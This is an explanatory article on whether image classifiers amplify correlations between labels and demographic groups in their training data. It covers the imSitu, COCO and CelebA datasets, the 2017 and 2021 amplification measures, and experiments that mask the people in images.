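# Do image classifiers amplify the correlations between labels and demographic groups in their training data?

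## What does it mean for a classifier to amplify a correlation?

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels, such as "cooking" or "oven", to pictures. Developers train it on a large collection of pictures that people have already labelled, then run it on new ones. These collections usually contain correlations between the labels and the demographic groups of the people pictured. For example, more of the cooks may be women, and more of the snowboarders may be men. The classifier can learn these correlations, and bias amplification occurs when a correlation is stronger in its predictions than in the training data.

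The standard example comes from imSitu, a dataset of photographs of people and animals doing things. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that women did the cooking in 67% of its training images of cooking, and men in the rest. They then trained a model to name both the activity and the person performing it (the "agent"). When they ran it on images outside the training set, women made up 84% of the agents in the images it labelled as cooking. The same result is also reported as women's lead over men, which grows from about 33 percentage points to 68 (in the 2017 paper's abstract), and as the ratio of women to men, which grows from two to one in the data to five to one in the predictions (in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* by Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018).

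A model that only reproduced the training statistics would identify the person as a woman in about 67% of the cooking images. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) take amplification as a sign that models do not always meet their developers' expectation that predictions will be in line with the data.

### Labels, groups and scores

A label (T in formulas) is what the classifier has to recognise, such as an object or an activity. A group (A) is the demographic category that the dataset assigns to the person in the image. Two co-occurrence rates can measure how strongly a label and a group are associated. One is the share of cooking images that show women, which is the 67% above. The other is the share of images of women that show cooking, which is much smaller because most images of women show something else. Researchers use both rates, and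 they do not always rise and fall together.

A classifier computes a score for each label, usually between 0 and 1, which is often read as a probability. It then makes a hard prediction that the label is present if the score is above a threshold, by default 0.5. If only one label can apply, such as a picture's main activity, it predicts the label with the highest score instead. Scores are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that 90% of the pictures with a score of 0.9 for cooking show cooking. Hall and colleagues note that large neural networks are often overconfident, meaning that fewer than 90% of their 90%-confident predictions are right. Amplification studies mostly count hard predictions, which discard information even when the scores are perfectly calibrated, because scores of 0.75 and 0.99 both become a yes.

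In the cooking comparison, Zhao and colleagues took the 67% from the training set and the 84% from predictions on a separate set, without using that set's own labels. The comparison also assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, with the same mix of people and activities apart from chance. If women were 75% of the cooks in the new pictures, a classifier that made no errors would predict 75%, and comparing that with 67% would show eight percentage points of amplification where there was none. Hall and colleagues avoid the problem by taking both rates from the test images.

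### Three datasets and where their gender labels come from

Much of the evidence comes from imSitu, COCO and CelebA. In none of them did the people in the pictures state their own gender.

Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi (2016), in *Situation Recognition*, built imSitu by searching Google for images of 504 verbs, which yielded 126,102 pictures. Three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then described each picture by choosing a noun for each role, such as who performs the activity (the agent), with what tool, and where. The gender label comes from the noun chosen for the agent. Workers could choose "man" or "woman", but also a noun like "vet", which doesn't indicate gender. Across all roles, not only agents, at least two of the three workers chose the same noun 76.8% of the time. For their study, Zhao and colleagues dropped the verbs that rarely involve humans, which left 212 verbs and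 roughly 60,000 images.

COCO is a collection of photographs with labels for 80 types of object but none for gender. Each picture has five captions, which Zhao and colleagues searched for the words "man" and "woman". When only one of the words appeared, they assigned that gender to the picture, and they removed pictures whose captions mentioned both. They kept only the 66 objects that appear reasonably often with people. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) report that men outnumber women in the resulting dataset by about two and a half to one.

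*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2015) introduced CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities' faces. Each photograph is labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, one of which is "Male". According to *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), the dataset's creators mention only "a professional labeling company" as the source of the labels. *Fairness GAN* (2018) reports second-hand that the labelers were 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China. In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) note that the documentation also doesn't explain how the annotators labeled ambiguous faces, and they treat "Male" as a category perceived from appearance.

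All of these labels are binary and record an onlooker's impression. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), calls such annotations proxies for the real values. This affects measurements of amplification because the labels supply the baseline. If a caption writer took a figure in a helmet and goggles for a man because snowboarders are usually men, the stereotype is already in the "true" rate, and a model that repeats it will not appear to amplify it.

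### Eighty pictures

Wang and Russakovsky illustrate the idea with a dataset of 80 pictures, 40 of women and 40 of men. Thirty of the women and ten of the men are painting. So 75% of the pictures of women show painting, compared with 25% of the pictures of men, a gap of 50 percentage points.

Suppose three hypothetical classifiers each decide only whether a picture shows painting. The first misses five women who are painting and wrongly labels five who are not, and it makes five of each mistake with the men. These errors cancel, so it still predicts painting for 30 women and 10 men. The second recognises every woman who is painting but adds six who are not, and it misses six of the ten men who are painting. The third misses six women who are painting and adds six men who are not.

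| Classifier | Women predicted as painting | Men predicted as painting | Gap | Accuracy, women / men | True-positive rate, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces | 30 of 40 (75%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 50 points | 75% / 75% | 83% / 50% |
| Amplifies | 36 of 40 (90%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 80 points | 85% / 85% | 100% / 40% |
| Dampens | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 20 points | 85% / 85% | 80% / 100% |

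The true-positive rate is the share of people who are painting whom the classifier recognises as painting. Dampening is negative amplification, and if it goes far enough it reverses the association. Hall and colleagues stress that zero amplification does not make a classifier unbiased. The classifier that reproduces the data still predicts painting three times as often for women as for men.

A short piece of arithmetic explains the table. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, work it out for software that grades school science answers, but it holds for any yes-or-no prediction. Within one group, the pictures that the classifier labels as painting are the correct ones plus the false positives. The pictures that really show painting are the same correct ones plus the false negatives, the painters whom the classifier overlooked. Subtract one from the other and the correct ones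 drop out:

P(T̂ = 1 | A = a) − P(T = 1 | A = a) = FPₐ − FNₐ

Here T̂ is the predicted label, and FPₐ and FNₐ are the false positives and false negatives as shares of everyone in group a. (The usual false-positive and false-negative rates divide by the actual negatives and actual positives instead.) For the amplifying classifier, the right-hand side is 6/40 − 0 = 15 percentage points for women and 0 − 6/40 = −15 points for men, so the gap between them grows by 30 points, from 50 to 80.

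A classifier therefore cannot amplify a correlation on images where it makes no errors, since both terms are zero. An inaccurate classifier amplifies only if its errors lean in the direction of the existing association, which is why the classifier in the first row does not amplify even though it is the least accurate of the three. Accuracy does limit the amount of amplification. A group's predicted rate cannot move by more than the group's error rate, so the gap between two groups cannot grow by more than the sum of their error rates. The amplifying classifier, with 15% errors in each group, reaches this limit because every error fits the stereotype. The 2017 imSitu model could have amplified much more, since it got the activity and a role's noun both right only about 24% of the time.

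### Two other things with the same name

Leino and colleagues define bias amplification as the rate at which a classifier predicts a class minus the true rate of that class, over all examples. This definition doesn't involve demographic groups. On a dataset about drug consumption, for instance, the more common of two classes made up 78% of cases, and their classifier predicted it about 12 percentage points too often. They say Zhao and colleagues used the term in this sense, and the two uses are connected, since "woman" can itself be the class that a model predicts. But the two quantities can easily differ. The amplifying classifier in the table labels 40 of the 80 pictures as painting, which is the correct total, so it shows no amplification by Leino's definition.

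The reverse case is just as easy to build. Let a classifier recognise every painter but add five false positives among the women and five among the men. It now predicts painting for 50 pictures instead of 40, an excess of 12.5 points, while the gap between women and men stays at 50. (Women's share of the predicted painters actually falls, from 75% to 70%. Whether this classifier reproduces the association or dampens it depends on which co-occurrence rate one looks at.)

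Some papers use "amplification" to describe differences in error rates between groups. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) compares the accuracy gap between models trained separately on each group with the gap in a single model trained on both. If the joint model has the wider gap, the paper calls this "difficulty amplification". This can happen even when the groups are equally large and group and label are not associated, and the paper distinguishes it from the amplification of correlations. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison with test error but calls a wider gap in the joint model "bias amplification", so a reader who knows the term from Zhao and colleagues could easily think the theory is about correlations.

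### Why gaps in accuracy do not reveal it

Audits of classifiers commonly compare accuracy between groups. That comparison doesn't reveal amplification in the table, where women and men have equal accuracy in every row, whether the association grows, shrinks or stays the same. The true-positive rate differs between the groups, but the gap doesn't track amplification. The classifier that reproduces the association in the data has a 33-point gap because it misses five painters in each group, which is a sixth of the women who paint but half of the men who do.

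A classifier can also amplify a correlation when its true-positive gap is zero. Wang and Russakovsky consider a classifier that makes mistakes only about women, 75% of whom are painting. If it wrongly labels four women as painting, the share of women it labels as painting rises to 85%. This amplifies the association, even though the classifier recognises every painter of either gender. If it instead misses four women who are painting, the share falls to 65%, which dampens the association. Its accuracy for women is 90% in both cases. The false-positive rate, which is the share of people not painting whom the classifier labels as painting, differs between men and women in the first case but not in the second.

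Hall and colleagues distinguish the measures by what they compare. Ordinary fairness measures describe only the model's behaviour, so they don't separate a disparity the model picked up from the data from one it added. The clearest example is demographic parity, which requires equal predicted rates for all groups. A perfect classifier fails it by 50 points on the 80 pictures without any amplification. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) draws a similar distinction and prefers amplification to gaps in accuracy or false positives, on the grounds that it concerns what a model learns rather than how often it is correct. Which measure is preferable depends on the purpose. A man who paints has reason to care about the true-positive rate, because the amplifying classifier has only a 40% probability of recognising him.

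The error rates do determine amplification when one takes them together with the true rates. If p is the share of a group that is really painting, the shift in that group's predicted rate is

false-positive rate × (1 − p) − (1 − true-positive rate) × p

and amplification is the difference between the shifts for the two groups. For the women in the first row this is 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.167 × 0.75, which is zero, and for the men it is 0.167 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25, which is zero again. The error rates of that classifier differ between women and men by 33 points on both counts, and the different values of p cancel the whole of it.

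## What did the first experiments find?

In a 2017 paper, Zhao and colleagues measured amplification in two tasks. On imSitu, the model had to name the activity in a picture and give a noun for each role in that activity, as the annotators had. On COCO, it had to list the objects in a picture and decide whether the person was a man or a woman. The analysis covers the 212 verbs and 66 objects that remained after filtering.

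In both tasks, the parts of an answer depend on each other. Someone who is cooking is probably holding a spatula, so a model that has recognised cooking can predict a spatula that is barely visible. Yatskar and colleagues had already found that predicting activities and objects jointly works better on such pictures than recognising each independently. Zhao and colleagues suspected that a model would fill in a likely gender in the same way.

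### A model that predicts gender and label together

Their model is a conditional random field, a method for choosing several related answers at once. A convolutional network (a neural network designed for images) first turns the picture into a list of numbers, its features f. The conditional random field then computes a positive number, called a potential, for every piece of a possible description. "Cooking" has a potential, and so do "cooking, with a woman as agent" and "cooking, with a man as agent". The model multiplies the potentials of all the pieces and picks the description with the largest product. For a verb v whose roles e take the nouns n:

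P(description | image) ∝ ψ(v) × ∏ ψ(v, e, n), where each ψ = exp(w · f + b)

The weights w determine how much each feature counts for or against a piece. The constant b is the same for every picture, so it can encode a fact about the training set, such as that the person cooking is usually a woman, and add that to the evidence from each picture.

The COCO model ties gender and label together even more tightly:

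P(description | image) ∝ ψ(gender) × ∏ ψ(gender, object)

This model scores each object only in combination with a gender. It has a potential for "keyboard, with a man" and another for "keyboard, with a woman", but none for "keyboard" alone.

### The 2017 measure

The measure starts from the share of a label's images that show a given group:

b(t, a) = c(t, a) / Σ c(t, a′)

Here c(t, a) is the number of images with label t and group a, and the sum runs over all groups. Zhao and colleagues computed this share once from the training labels, written b\*, and once from the model's predictions on new images, written b̂. Mean amplification is then

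(1 / number of labels) × Σ [b̂(t, a) − b\*(t, a)]

where the sum includes only pairs with b\*(t, a) above 1 divided by the number of groups. With two genders that cut-off is one half, so each label counts once, for whichever gender is the majority in its training images.

For the verb "serving", men were 40.2% of the agents in the training set and women were 59.8%, so the measure uses women's share. In the predictions, men's share fell to 12.2% and women's rose to 87.8%. The amplification for serving is 0.878 − 0.598 = 0.280. If women's share had dropped to 50% instead, serving would have contributed −0.098, which is dampening.

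The cut-off of one half makes sense for imSitu, where men and women are about equally common. (In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, a similar filter left 10,794 pictures of male agents and 9,998 of female agents.) It fits COCO badly because COCO has two and a half men for every woman. An object unrelated to gender would appear with men about 71% of the time, and the measure would still count it as associated with men.

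### Five points on average, and much more for some labels

The training data were already skewed. In imSitu, 64.6% of the verbs had mostly male agents, and for nearly half of all verbs, at least 70% of the images showed agents of the same gender. Images of shopping and washing showed mostly women, while images of driving and coaching showed mostly men. In COCO, 86.6% of the objects appeared mostly with men, though much of that is because the dataset contains more men than women.

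Zhao and colleagues report results on two sets of images not used for training, a development set for checking the model while building it and a test set for the final evaluation.

| Labels | Images | Mean amplification | Labels whose gender share moved by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu verbs | Development | 0.050 | 154 of 212 |
| imSitu verbs | Test | 0.042 | 149 of 212 |
| COCO objects | Development | 0.032 | 40 of 66 |
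| COCO objects | Test | 0.040 | 38 of 66 |

For COCO's development set, the paper reports 0.036 in its text but 0.032 in its table. The text also reports that 65.67% of objects were amplified. That equals 44 out of 67, and no whole number out of 66 gives that percentage, so the text may describe a slightly different run or list of objects. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

Amplification was larger where the training data were more skewed. Verbs with a training share above 0.7 for one gender had a mean amplification of 0.072, and objects above that level had 0.081. By subtraction, the less skewed verbs averaged about 0.03 and the less skewed objects at most about 0.01. This is a little surprising, since a label that is already 90% male can gain at most ten points. For the verb "tuning", the share of male agents rose from 87.8% in the training set to 100% in the predictions.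 Among the COCO objects, keyboard and mouse each shifted towards men by more than 0.10 (from 0.70 to 0.83 for keyboard, according to Wang and Russakovsky), while knives, forks and spoons shifted towards women.

The abstract's 33% and 68% for cooking are percentage-point gaps between women's and men's shares, but its wording, "over 33% more likely", is easy to misread. In the usual sense of "more likely", women were about 100% more likely than men to be the cook in the training data. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) makes this mistake, although two of its four authors had worked on the original study. It states that the training set has 30% more images of women cooking than of men cooking, which would make women 57% of the cooks rather than 67%. The gap also grows by twice as much as women's share does, so the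 figure to compare with the mean of 0.050 is the 0.17 by which women's share of the cooks rose. By that comparison, cooking is an extreme case, with more than three times the average amplification.

### Many labels moved the other way

Only 97 of the 212 verbs (45.75%) showed amplification. The mean is positive because the correlations strengthened more for those verbs than they weakened for the others. For all 212 to average 0.050, the 97 must have averaged at least 0.11.

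The table implies that many of the remaining verbs moved against the skew in the training data. Men's share of the agents changed by more than 0.05 for 154 verbs, so even if all 97 amplified verbs are among them, at least 57 others moved that far against the skew. (Zhao and colleagues describe the 154 as verbs whose bias grew by over 5%, but their formula counts shifts in either direction, and only 97 verbs were amplified.) The model therefore amplifies gender bias on average, even though more than half the verbs show no amplification.

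Some of this scatter must be due to chance. imSitu's development set has 25,200 pictures for its original 504 verbs, or 50 per verb. A share of 0.70 estimated from 50 pictures has a standard error of about 0.065, which is larger than a shift of 0.05 in one verb, and Zhao and colleagues give no confidence intervals. But chance should push verbs in both directions, and averaging over 212 verbs cancels most of it, so chance poorly explains a mean of 0.050. Chance in the training shares would, if anything, produce dampening, because a verb that looks very skewed by chance tends to be less skewed in new pictures.

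The size of the mean amplification is less certain than its direction. Jia and colleagues repeated the imSitu experiment with the same kind of model and the same measure, and found a mean amplification of 0.097, about twice the original figure. Their model's accuracy (23.2%) was nearly the same as the original's.

### ImageNet's basketball pictures

Another 2017 study, *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* by Stock and Cisse, looked at race in a classifier that had no race label to predict. The pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, one of which is basketball. Stock and Cisse examined which basketball pictures a standard convolutional network, ResNet-101, recognised most securely. They altered the pixels of a picture in small steps, each of which made the correct answer less likely. They called a picture a "prototype" if the network still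 recognised it after the maximum number of steps, which was ten in their tests of the method, and a "criticism" if the answer changed after one step or a few. They then inspected a small subset of each by eye.

| Basketball pictures | With at least one Black person | With at least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

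Stock and Cisse concluded that the network had learned to treat pictures of Black people as typical of basketball. As a further check, they collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet whose main visible difference was the people's skin colour. In each pair, the network labelled the picture with a Black person as basketball and gave the other picture a different label.

The 78% and 90% describe only the pictures whose predicted label was hardest and easiest to change, in a hand-inspected subset whose size the paper does not give. To measure amplification in the sense used so far, one would have to compare the 53% with the share of Black people across all the images the network classified as basketball, which nobody counted. The examples of prototypes and criticisms that the paper prints are also test images, while the 53% and 55% come from training images. Even so, the percentages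 are easy to mistake for a measure of amplification. Leino and colleagues, for example, present the 78% as the share of all images classified as basketball that show Black people, and the 90% as the share of misclassified basketball pictures that show white people.

Race and label may have been correlated in the training data even though the basketball class was nearly balanced. Stock and Cisse suggest that Black people may be rarer in ImageNet's other classes. If they appeared in 53% of the basketball pictures and 5% of the rest, a Black person in a picture would be strong evidence for basketball, and a network that used this evidence would be following a correlation in its training data. The study doesn't establish whether the network also strengthened that correlation.

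Later work gives the finding mixed support. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced a method that finds the direction in a network's internal activity corresponding to a concept, such as "female". The method then measures the share of a class's pictures for which a small move in that direction would raise the class's score. In two other ImageNet networks, it linked the apron class to the concept "female" and the ping-pong ball class to a particular race. The second result fits Stock and Cisse's observation that their network often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red as ping-pong balls.

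But this method measures how often the score would rise, not by how much. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, showed on artificial images that it can flag a concept that the network doesn't use. They then tested the basketball class again with a newer network, and the original method gave race a score of 0.91 out of 1. When they accounted for the size of the effect, the results for race and gender were indistinguishable from chance, and the ball mattered most, followed by the hoop. They warn that this doesn't prove the network unbiased. Their test for race was also weak, because the direction they found separated darker from lighter skin with only 75% accuracy.

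### Which prediction was wrong?

The 2017 measure doesn't use the correct labels for the new images, so very different mistakes can produce the same score. Suppose 100 new pictures show cooking, 67 with women and 33 with men. If the model labels all of them as cooking but labels 17 of the men as women, women make up 84% of the people it labels as cooking. The share is also 84% if the model gets every person's gender right but misses the cooking in 20 of the pictures of men, which leaves 67 women and 13 men. It is 84% again if the model labels all 100 pictures correctly but also labels about 106 pictures of women doing something else as cooking.

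The first model misgenders men who cook, and the other two misjudge what people are doing. They need different fixes, yet each scores 0.17 for cooking. Wang and Russakovsky later compared the released COCO predictions with the true labels and traced the keyboard result to the gender prediction. They also found that changing only the threshold for predicting "man" cut the mean on COCO's test images from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues had reduced it to 0.021 by adjusting the predictions to keep each label's gender ratio near its training value.

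The experiments also provide little evidence about classifiers that never predict gender, which include most object and activity recognisers. Such a model outputs "cooking" without a gender for the cook, so the measure can't be applied unless someone substitutes the true gender. The model also lacks the potentials that link "woman" to "cooking" in a conditional random field. These are an obvious possible cause of amplification, because they let the model rely on the training ratio when a picture is unclear. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their results with those of a model that predicts gender and label separately, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that it is unclear whether other kinds of predictor would amplify more or less.

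## Does the person sway the label, or the label the person?

The 2017 measure counts pairs of predictions, such as "keyboard, with a man", and a surplus of such pairs can arise in two ways. A classifier may be more likely to predict a keyboard when the image shows a man, which is group-to-label amplification (A→T). Or it may be more likely to predict that a person is a man when the image shows a keyboard, which is label-to-group amplification (T→A). A classifier that predicts objects but not gender can only amplify from group to label.

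Wang and Russakovsky built their 2021 measure to separate the two directions. They also objected to how the 2017 measure selects the associations it counts. Small tables of counts show the problems.

### Associations the 2017 measure leaves out

The cut-off in the 2017 measure can exclude associations that grow stronger. Suppose there are three groups, and a classifier that always gets the person's group right:

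| Group | Images with the label | Images without it | Images predicted to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

In group 2, 20% of the images have the label, and the classifier never predicts it. In group 3, 67% have it, and the classifier predicts it for every image. Both changes strengthen the existing association, but the 2017 score is zero because it counts only groups with more than a third of the 70 images that have the label. Only group 1 passes that cut-off, and its share is 40 out of 70 in both the data and the predictions.

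With two groups the omission does less harm, because one group's gain in share is the other's loss, but the size of the score becomes erratic. Suppose group 3 is removed and the classifier misses the label in all ten images of group 2 that have it. Group 1's share then rises from 80% to 100%, which scores 0.2. If the classifier instead adds the label to the ten images of group 1 that lack it, the share rises only to 83%, which scores 0.033. In both cases the classifier makes ten errors that fit the association, and the gap between the two groups' rates grows from 60 points to 80.

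### Why ovens counted as men's

A more serious problem appears when one group is much commoner than the other:

| Group | Images with the label | Images without it | Images predicted to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Women | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Two thirds of the images of women have the label, compared with one third of the images of men, so the label is associated with women. Men still appear in 60% of the images with the label because there are three times as many men as women. The classifier amplifies the association with women as much as possible by predicting the label for every woman and no man. Men's share of the images given the label falls from 60% to zero, so the 2017 measure gives a score of −0.6, which looks like strong dampening.

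In COCO, about 71% of the people are men, so the 2017 measure treats any object with a male share between 50% and 71% as linked to men, even though it appears in a larger share of the images of women. Ovens, for example, have a male share of 56%. If ovens were unrelated to gender, 1.29% of all images would show a man and an oven, but Wang and Russakovsky found that only 1.03% do. Their figures imply that ovens appear in about 1.5% of the images of men and nearly 3% of the images of women. In the predictions released with the 2017 study, the male share for ovens was ten percentage points lower than in the data. The model had strengthened the link between women and ovens, but the 2017 measure counted this as dampening.

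### Different mistakes, identical predictions

Mistakes as different as those in the earlier cooking example can even produce the same complete table of predictions. Take 100 pictures of women and 100 of men:

| | Cooking | Not cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Women, true labels | 60 | 40 |
| Men, true labels | 40 | 60 |
| Women, as predicted | 80 | 20 |
| Men, as predicted | 20 | 80 |

Classifier G makes mistakes only about gender. It recognises every activity, but classifies 20 male cooks as female and 20 female non-cooks as male. Classifier L makes mistakes only about the label. It gets everyone's gender right, but misses the cooking in 20 pictures of men and reports cooking in 20 pictures of women who are doing something else. Both produce the predictions in the table, so any score that uses predictions alone is the same for both. The 2017 measure gives both 0.20, because women's share of the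 cooks rises from 60% to 80% in the predictions.

Separating the two kinds of error requires the true labels of the test images. Wang and Russakovsky used them to examine the keyboard example from the 2017 study. Men appear in 70% of the images that contain a keyboard, but the model predicted a man in 78% of them. Among images of men, 0.32% contain a keyboard, but the model predicted one in only 0.20%. Because the model overpredicted men but not keyboards, Wang and Russakovsky attributed the amplification to the gender predictor.

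That diagnosis is plausible, but keyboard is a weaker example of amplification than it looks. Its male share of 70% is close to men's share of all the images (71.2%), so there was little male association to amplify. The model also predicted "man" too often, for 75.6% of images. If this 4.4-point surplus applied equally to keyboard images, it would explain about half of their eight-point shift. (The threshold change that nearly removed the mean 2017 score on COCO worked by eliminating this surplus.) The figures for men don't show whether the object predictor weakened the association, since it may have missed just as many keyboards in the images of women.

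### The directional measure, term by term

The 2021 measure gives one score for each direction. Both use the same sum over every pair of a group a and a label t:

BiasAmp→ = (1 / (number of groups × number of labels)) × Σ [y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)]

The term y records whether the group and the label go together. It is 1 if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and 0 otherwise:

y = 1 if P(A = a, T = t) > P(A = a) × P(T = t)

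For ovens, y is 1 for women and 0 for men. The term Δ is the change in a co-occurrence rate, and it differs between the directions:

- Group to label: Δ = P(T̂ = t | A = a) − P(T = t | A = a)
- Label to group: Δ = P(Â = a | T = t) − P(A = a | T = t)

A hat marks a prediction. The group-to-label score is based on how often the classifier predicts the label in images that truly show group a. The label-to-group score is based on how often it predicts the group in images that truly have label t. When y is 0, the formula reverses the sign of Δ, so predicting ovens less often for men adds to the score, as does predicting them more often for women.

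Wang and Russakovsky calculate y from the training set and everything else from the test set. A difference in composition between the two sets therefore can't be mistaken for amplification, unless it changes which associations are positive.

Classifier G labels 80 of the 100 people in pictures of cooking as women, when 60 are women. So Δ is 0.20 for women, where y is 1, and −0.20 for men, where y is 0. The sign is reversed where y is 0, so both contribute 0.20, and the label-to-group score is their average, 0.20. The group-to-label score is zero because G gets every activity right. Classifier L predicts cooking for 80% of women and 20% of men, when the true rates are 60% and 40%. Its group-to-label score is therefore 0.20, and its label-to-group score is zero.

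With two groups, the group-to-label score for a label correlated with one of them is half the growth in the gap between their rates. The amplifying classifier in the example of the 80 painting pictures widened the gap from 50 to 80 points, so it scores 0.15. The measure also corrects the scores in the other examples. The classifier that scored zero with three groups now scores 0.178, the one that scored −0.6 now scores 0.333, and the two that made ten errors each both score 0.10.

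Wang and Russakovsky point out that the arrow does not stand for a proven cause. A positive label-to-group score for ovens means that the classifier's gender errors on pictures of ovens lean towards predicting women. The classifier might be responding to the oven, to the kitchen around it, or to an apron, and finding out which requires changing the pictures.

### Hiding the people

Wang and Russakovsky trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network already trained on ImageNet, to predict gender and the 2017 study's 66 objects from COCO images. They trained it five times in each of three conditions: with the original images, with a noisy mask over each person, and with a full mask over each person. The table gives means with 95% confidence intervals.

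| Images | 2017 measure | Group to label | Label to group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0101 ± 0.0040 | 0.0009 ± 0.0017 | 0.0267 ± 0.0127 |
| Noisy mask | 0.0141 ± 0.0080 | −0.0042 ± 0.0014 | 0.0425 ± 0.0089 |
| Full mask | 0.0193 ± 0.0055 | −0.0051 ± 0.0019 | 0.0491 ± 0.0092 |

Unlike the 2017 conditional random field, which predicted gender and objects jointly, this network computes a separate score for gender and for each object from the same picture. Wang and Russakovsky also set the thresholds so that each label came up about as often as it should. The 2017 measure is still above zero on the original images, at about a quarter of the 0.040 that the 2017 study found on COCO's test set. So some amplification remains without joint prediction or the surplus of men, although the comparison can't show how much each had contributed.

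Label-to-group amplification is clearly present on the original images, and it nearly doubles when full masks hide the people. The network must then predict gender from the surroundings, and it relies more on the objects. The interval for the original images ends just below the start of the full-mask interval, so the increase is probably real. It is unclear whether hiding the whole person has more effect than hiding part, because the intervals for the two masks overlap. The 2017 measure also rises, which Wang and Russakovsky call misleading because someone who saw only that number might conclude that removing gender cues had made the object predictions more biased.

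The group-to-label score, by contrast, is indistinguishable from zero on the original images. The amplification measured on COCO therefore comes mostly from the network guessing gender from context. If the gender output were removed, little measured amplification would remain.

The appendix breaks the results down by object. On the original images, label-to-group scores are positive for 47 of the 66 objects, and the largest is 0.27 for baseball gloves. Group-to-label scores are split almost evenly, with 32 positive and 34 negative. Under the full mask, label-to-group scores rise for 42 objects and fall for 24. Keyboard has the largest rise, from 0.016 to 0.31, so the network relies far more on the desk setting to guess gender when the person is hidden.

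The breakdown also casts doubt on the trend in group-to-label scores. Its label-to-group scores average to the value in the main results, but its group-to-label scores don't. They average about −0.0004 on the original images, −0.0004 with noisy masks and −0.0008 with full masks, so by these figures hiding people hardly changes the score. The paper doesn't explain why these averages differ from the main results.

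### What a score near zero can hide

Wang and Russakovsky expected group-to-label amplification to decrease under the masks, because a hidden person can't influence the prediction of an object. This explains a fall to zero but not below it. A likely reason for the negative values is that ordinary errors dilute an association. Suppose an object detector has no information about gender and is equally good for women and men. The gap between the groups' predicted rates is then

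(true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true gap

If the detector finds 60% of ovens and never reports one by mistake, it reports ovens for 60% as many women and 60% as many men as it should. The gap between women and men also shrinks to 60% of its true size, which counts as dampening. So a classifier that ignores gender would usually have a negative score, and a score of zero may mean that seeing the person widened the gap just enough to offset the dampening. The difference between the original and the masked images in the main results fits this reading. But masks can also cover parts of objects, such as a phone in someone's hand, and the extra misses would lower the score even if the classifier ignored gender.

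Group-to-label scores are also small because most objects are rare. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 pictures of women, 10 of them with a laptop, and 1,000 pictures of men, 20 of them with a laptop. A classifier that makes mistakes only about laptops might report laptops in 5 of the pictures of women and 25 of the pictures of men. Laptops are then five times as common among men as among women in the predictions, up from twice as common in the actual pictures, but the gap has grown only from one percentage point to two, and the group-to-label score is 0.005.

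Now suppose a classifier identifies every laptop correctly but mistakes 5 of the 10 women with laptops for men. Men's share of the laptop pictures again rises from 67% to 83%, or five to one. The label-to-group amplification score is 0.167. Both classifiers get 0.167 on the 2017 measure, but their directional scores differ by a factor of 33, because the first is a share of all the images of a group and the second is a share of the few images with a laptop. For this reason, Wang and Russakovsky warn in their appendix against comparing the sizes of the two scores, and would compare values only within one direction and one dataset.

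The estimates of 0.0267 and 0.0009 therefore do not show that one direction is thirty times as strong as the other. The contrast on COCO is supported by the interval for 0.0267 excluding zero while the interval for 0.0009 includes it. The second interval also does not rule out an effect of practical importance. Its upper end, 0.0026, corresponds to the gap growing by about half a percentage point on average. The true gap for ovens is only about 1.3 points, so if all the objects were like ovens, the network could have widened their gaps by 40% and the result would still fall inside the interval.

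### Later results on real images

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, repeated the masking experiment with a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. They chose 12 COCO objects for which neither gender outnumbered the other by three to one or more. The directional label-to-group score rose at every masking step, from −0.0227 on the original images to 0.0601 when a box covered the whole person. The estimated share of each gender prediction that came from pixels outside the person also grew, from 38% to 52%.

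The effect of hiding people therefore seems robust. On ordinary images, however, their network dampened the associations from label to group, whereas VGG16 had amplified them. The network, the number of objects and the balance of genders all changed between the two experiments, so we can't tell which of them turned amplification into dampening. The finding that classifiers over-rely on context when guessing gender on COCO evidently does not hold for every network and selection of objects, at least when the person is visible.

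Image captions raise the same question of direction. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) give the example of a model captioning a picture of a woman holding a knife. If seeing a woman makes the model more likely to mention a knife, they would train it on more pictures of women with other objects. If seeing a knife makes it more likely to say "woman", they would add pictures of men with knives. For the captioning model BLIP, they found that the directional label-to-group score for gender rose from 0.0041 to 0.0108 as masks hid more of the person. The score for skin tone rose from −0.0096 to 0.0074, although it did not change at the first masking step.

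Correcting bias in one direction can worsen it in the other. Wang and Russakovsky show this with captions from Equalizer, a model designed to get gendered words right. For an image that an ordinary model captioned as a man and a baby elephant standing in water, Equalizer correctly wrote "woman" but also wrongly said she was wearing a bikini. The evidence is a handful of selected captions, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

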